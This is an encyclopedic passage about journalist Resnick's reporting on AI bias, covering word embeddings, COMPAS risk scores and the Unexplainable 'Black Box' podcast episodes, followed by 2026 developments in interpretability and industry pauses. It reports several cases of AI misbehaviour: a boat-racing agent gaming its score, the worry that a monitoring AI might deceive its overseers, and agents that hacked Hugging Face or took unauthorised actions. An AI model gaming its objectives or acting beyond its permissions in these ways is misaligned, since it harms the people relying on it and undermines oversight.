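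The audio podcast had reached 309 episodes by 4 November 2026, according to the analytics service Pod Engine, with new ones on Mondays and Wednesdays. The team is Hassenfeld, Pinkerton, Hoddinott and Julia Longoria. Resnick is not on it, but Hassenfeld and Pinkerton still thank him in the closing credits for co-creating the show. Automated podcast indexes pick up these thanks, so his name keeps appearing beside episodes he did not work on.

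## Writing and editing on artificial intelligence

Resnick was writing about artificial intelligence several years before ChatGPT. His own articles are about software that learns patterns from human speech and records, including unwanted ones. In 2023 he edited a two-part *Unexplainable* series on how little researchers understood about newer systems.

### Sorting politicians by their words

In July 2015, near the end of his time at National Journal, Resnick reported on a program that could predict a politician's party from speech. The political analytics firm Quorum had built it with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Quorum's co-founder Jonathan Marks and his team fed it House and Senate floor speeches, and it searched for words that one party used much more than the other, such as "bureaucrats" for Republicans and "wealthiest"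 for Democrats. The word "America" didn't help much because both parties said it often.

The word lists in Nextgov's *Computers Can Tell Republicans From Democrats Based on How They Talk* (2015) also show how much such a program depends on the speeches it is trained on. "Obama administration" was a Republican phrase and "Republican budget" was a Democratic one, presumably because politicians name the people they are attacking. The program would probably do worse after a change of president.

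Marks told Resnick that party explained about 80 percent of the variation in what representatives said, which is different from how often the program guessed the party correctly. Resnick did not report that figure, or whether Quorum had tried the program on speeches it had not already processed.

### Measuring prejudice in a list of numbers

In April 2017, Resnick wrote a Vox article on how AI learns to be racist. It covered a new study in *Science* by the computer scientists Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They examined word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in text. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar lists because people write about them in similar ways. The embeddings in this study had 300 numbers for each word and were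 computed from about 840 billion words of web text.

Caliskan and her colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Many people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, which psychologists take as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Software has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers measured how similar the lists of numbers were. They used cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

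A word's association score is its average similarity to a set of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. In an invented example, "rose" has a similarity of 0.5 to "love" and 0.3 to "peace", but only 0.1 to "filth" and 0.2 to "poison". The averages are 0.40 and 0.15, so "rose" scores 0.25. If "tulip" scores 0.15, "moth" −0.15 and "wasp" −0.25, the flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.20, a gap of 0.40. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.21, gives an effect size of roughly 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

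In the real data, the effect size was 1.50 for flowers and insects and 1.41 for typically white American and typically African American names, so the white names were much closer to the pleasant words. Men's names were closer than women's to words about careers, and women's names were closer to words about family. The researchers warned against comparing these figures directly with human results because they had tested words, not people.

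Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the link between a job's name and female words closely matched the share of US workers in that job who were women. Princeton University's *Biased bots* (2017) describes the biases as ranging from a harmless preference for flowers to discriminatory views on race and gender. The numbers alone can't show whether an association reflects a fact about employment or a prejudice, so a person has to decide which associations a program should be allowed to use.

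Resnick explained the names result by saying that African American names are more likely to appear online near unpleasant words, because "people on the internet say awful things". That is probably part of the reason, but the study could not distinguish insults from crime reports or articles condemning discrimination, which also put names near unpleasant words.

In a passage that Daily Kos quoted, he also suggested that the Implicit Association Test might suit computers better than people, who give inconsistent answers. A fixed set of embeddings returns the same score every time, but embeddings trained on different text could produce a different score. Even a consistent score does not show how a program that uses the embeddings will treat people.

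### Resnick's argument about biased software

Resnick returned to the subject after the conservative site the Daily Wire mocked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a new member of Congress, for saying that algorithms automate human assumptions. Vox published the new article on 23 January 2019, according to GW Engineering's *Dr. Caliskan quoted in Vox article* (2019). The copy of Vox's *Yes, artificial intelligence can be racist* (2019) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has no byline, but its writer mentions interviewing Caliskan in 2017, so it is almost certainly Resnick's.

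He sided with Ocasio-Cortez. He argued that people trust software to be impartial, but machine learning programs learn from the world as it is, including past decisions that were often unfair. Caliskan told him that "machines are trained on human data. And humans are biased." In his view, a program trained on unfair decisions will repeat them on a larger scale than any one prejudiced person could.

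Resnick added that it is not always clear how these programs reach an answer. He described a Chinese study whose program supposedly picked out criminals from photographs of their faces with 89.5 percent accuracy. Many experts doubted it, and Resnick asked whether the program was responding to ethnic features or to signs of a poor upbringing, which a high accuracy figure cannot show.

### The dispute over court risk scores

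Resnick's main example was a May 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Its reporters studied COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years.

Resnick wrote that the software rated black people as higher risk than white people. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because more of the black defendants in the data later faced new charges. ProPublica found stronger evidence in the software's mistakes.

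| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced a new charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those with no new charge | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new charge | 28% | 48% |
| Faced a new charge, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who faced no new charge were almost twice as likely as white defendants who faced none to have been rated medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge wants to know what a score means, and a medium or high score meant about the same for both groups, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants who received one faced a new charge.

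Both sides had the arithmetic right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of people flagged as risky who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

A tool might have *v* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.4 for two groups of 100 people. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not, or 40 percent. If 20 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, or 10 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless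 the predictions are perfect. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more in a courtroom, even if the software improves.

Resnick was also imprecise about the data. He wrote that the program had learned from "real-world incarceration data" who was likely to end up in jail. Northpointe kept its exact calculation secret, but it designed the score to predict new offences, measured by arrests, rather than jail terms. The score drew on 137 questions, none about race, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records.

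His broader argument still holds after the correction, because arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests will overstate how dangerous black people are. But ProPublica used the same kind of records to decide who had reoffended, so this bias would affect its error rates too.

### The Black Box

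In July 2023, *Unexplainable* devoted two episodes to AI, titled *The Black Box*. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not understood. Hassenfeld reported and produced both episodes. Resnick and Katherine Wells edited them, according to the credits of Hassenfeld's *We don’t know how AI works…* (2023) and the transcript in Podchaser's *The Black Box* (2023). The opinions in the series are those of Hassenfeld and his guests. Resnick has warned about biased software in his own articles, but he has made no known statement on the wider risks the series discusses, such as losing control of AI systems.

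#### Why researchers could not read a language model

The main guest on the first question was Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who also worked at the AI company Anthropic. *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (Hassenfeld, 2023) is an edited version of the interview. In it, Bowman explained that a system like ChatGPT starts as a kind of autocomplete. It processes text from the web one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts it towards the word that actually came next. After months of this, test users rate whole responses, and further training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they like.

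Nobody writes rules for grammar or rhyme at any stage. Bowman contrasted this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, where an engineer can point to the code that works out positions seven moves ahead. Researchers can see every number inside ChatGPT but do not know what the numbers mean. He compared the researchers to gardeners clipping a hedge into shape without understanding the plant's biology.

The size of the systems made this worse. Bowman said the networks had hundreds of billions of connections, so even if one person could make sense of a small piece in a few hours, studying a whole network would take everyone on Earth. As developers trained larger systems, new abilities also appeared that no one had designed. His most worrying example was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could guide a layperson fairly well through building a biological weapons lab. OpenAI then spent months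 training the model not to give such help.

Interpretability is research into how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Bowman described two approaches, finding meaning in the numbers of existing systems and designing new systems whose parts are understandable from the start. He thought progress on both was too slow. He saw only "the tiniest of exceptions" to the general ignorance, a fair description in 2023. Researchers had traced a few small mechanisms in language models, such as one that continues a repeated sequence, but had not come close to tracing how a model produces a whole answer.

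#### The boat race

The second episode is about what can go wrong when people rely on such systems. Hassenfeld opens with a story from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about his earlier job at OpenAI. Amodei had set an AI to teach itself the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, expecting it to learn to finish the course. When he came back, the boat was circling a lagoon, on fire and crashing into other boats, while its score kept rising. The game gave points for hitting power-ups but none for finishing first, and the power-ups in the lagoon reappeared every few seconds.

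Hassenfeld uses the boat to introduce the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The designers wanted the system to race but had asked it for points. The example is clear but also easy, because anyone watching the screen could see the failure, and Amodei soon found the cause without reading the network's numbers. Seeing how a system reached its decision would help a great deal in harder cases, where nobody notices that the score differs from the real aim.

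Hassenfeld's next example is close in subject to Resnick's own articles. Amazon trained a hiring program on ten years of résumés, and it learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Hassenfeld says Amazon only tested the program and never used it in the real world. Amazon said the same, but Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations, though they did not rely on them alone.

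#### Why institutions use AI anyway

Kelsey Piper, then a Vox reporter, gave Hassenfeld economic reasons why companies accept these risks. Software is much cheaper than paying people to screen thousands of applicants or decide on salaries, so a company may think the savings are worth an occasional disaster. Companies that refuse could lose business to cheaper rivals. Armies are under the same pressure, because no country wants to rely on slow human decisions when its enemy does not.

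Piper also thought that success would make people careless, which could be dangerous even if the AI had no intent to harm anyone. An AI that plays the board game Go sometimes finds a brilliant move that no master would have considered. In the real world, she said, an equally original plan might have side effects that nobody has evaluated. If the first few strange recommendations work, people may follow the next one, assuming it is based on something they missed.

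Piper said less about human recruiters, who are also biased. A company cannot measure a recruiter's bias by giving that person ten thousand test résumés. Software can be tested like this, which is why Caliskan and her colleagues could measure the prejudice in word embeddings so precisely. But this is not an argument for using AI in hiring unless somebody does the testing and acts on the results.

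#### Samuel's case for slowing down

Sigal Samuel, who wrote about AI and ethics for Vox, doubted that there would be a purely technical solution. Powerful systems might be hard to interpret because they are complex. Some researchers proposed using one AI to monitor another, but Samuel pointed out that they would then have to make sure the monitor was not deceiving them.

Samuel preferred regulation. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and she asked why AI companies should not have to do the same. The European Union was then working on such rules for high-risk uses and adopted them in 2024. Hassenfeld objected that drug regulators have established clinical tests, whereas researchers often discovered what an AI system could do only after its release. He also noted that governments had a poor record of holding large technology companies to account. Samuel's own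 cynical explanation for AI companies' requests for regulation was that they could appear responsible while keeping control of their data and avoiding outside audits.

Samuel wanted developers to stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or at least to release it more slowly. Hassenfeld suggested that governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips. Samuel did not support the indefinite ban that one researcher had called for in Time magazine, because it would mean giving up new medicines and economic growth that might reduce poverty.

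Samuel cited human cloning, which scientists could pursue but mostly do not, as evidence that such restraint is possible. The comparison is weaker than she made it sound, because few companies stood to make money from cloning people and no army needed to do it before its rivals did. Piper had described both pressures earlier in the episode. Samuel did recognise that societies tend to build safeguards only after a catastrophe.

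### The same questions in 2026

Researchers can now see much more inside AI systems than Bowman could in 2023, although they disagree about how significant this progress is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay on neurons, the small units that make up a network. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which would make single neurons almost meaningless. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that they had misread the evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

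In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons' responses have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model, by its most generous measure. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

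Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers still understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata may both be roughly right, because someone can know what most of a model's parts respond to without knowing how billions of them combine to produce a particular answer.

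AI companies have begun, in a small way, the slowdown that Samuel wanted. OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause in August 2026 after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. As Samuel feared, the companies waited until something went wrong, though the harm was far smaller than the catastrophes she had in mind.

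In September, Amodei, whose burning boat had opened the second episode, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with what AI could do. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the industry should not be left to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Samuel had raised a similar suspicion about companies that ask for regulation.

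Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for AI legislation and listing steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes one of the principles as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by then lasted only weeks, whereas Samuel had asked for a few years.
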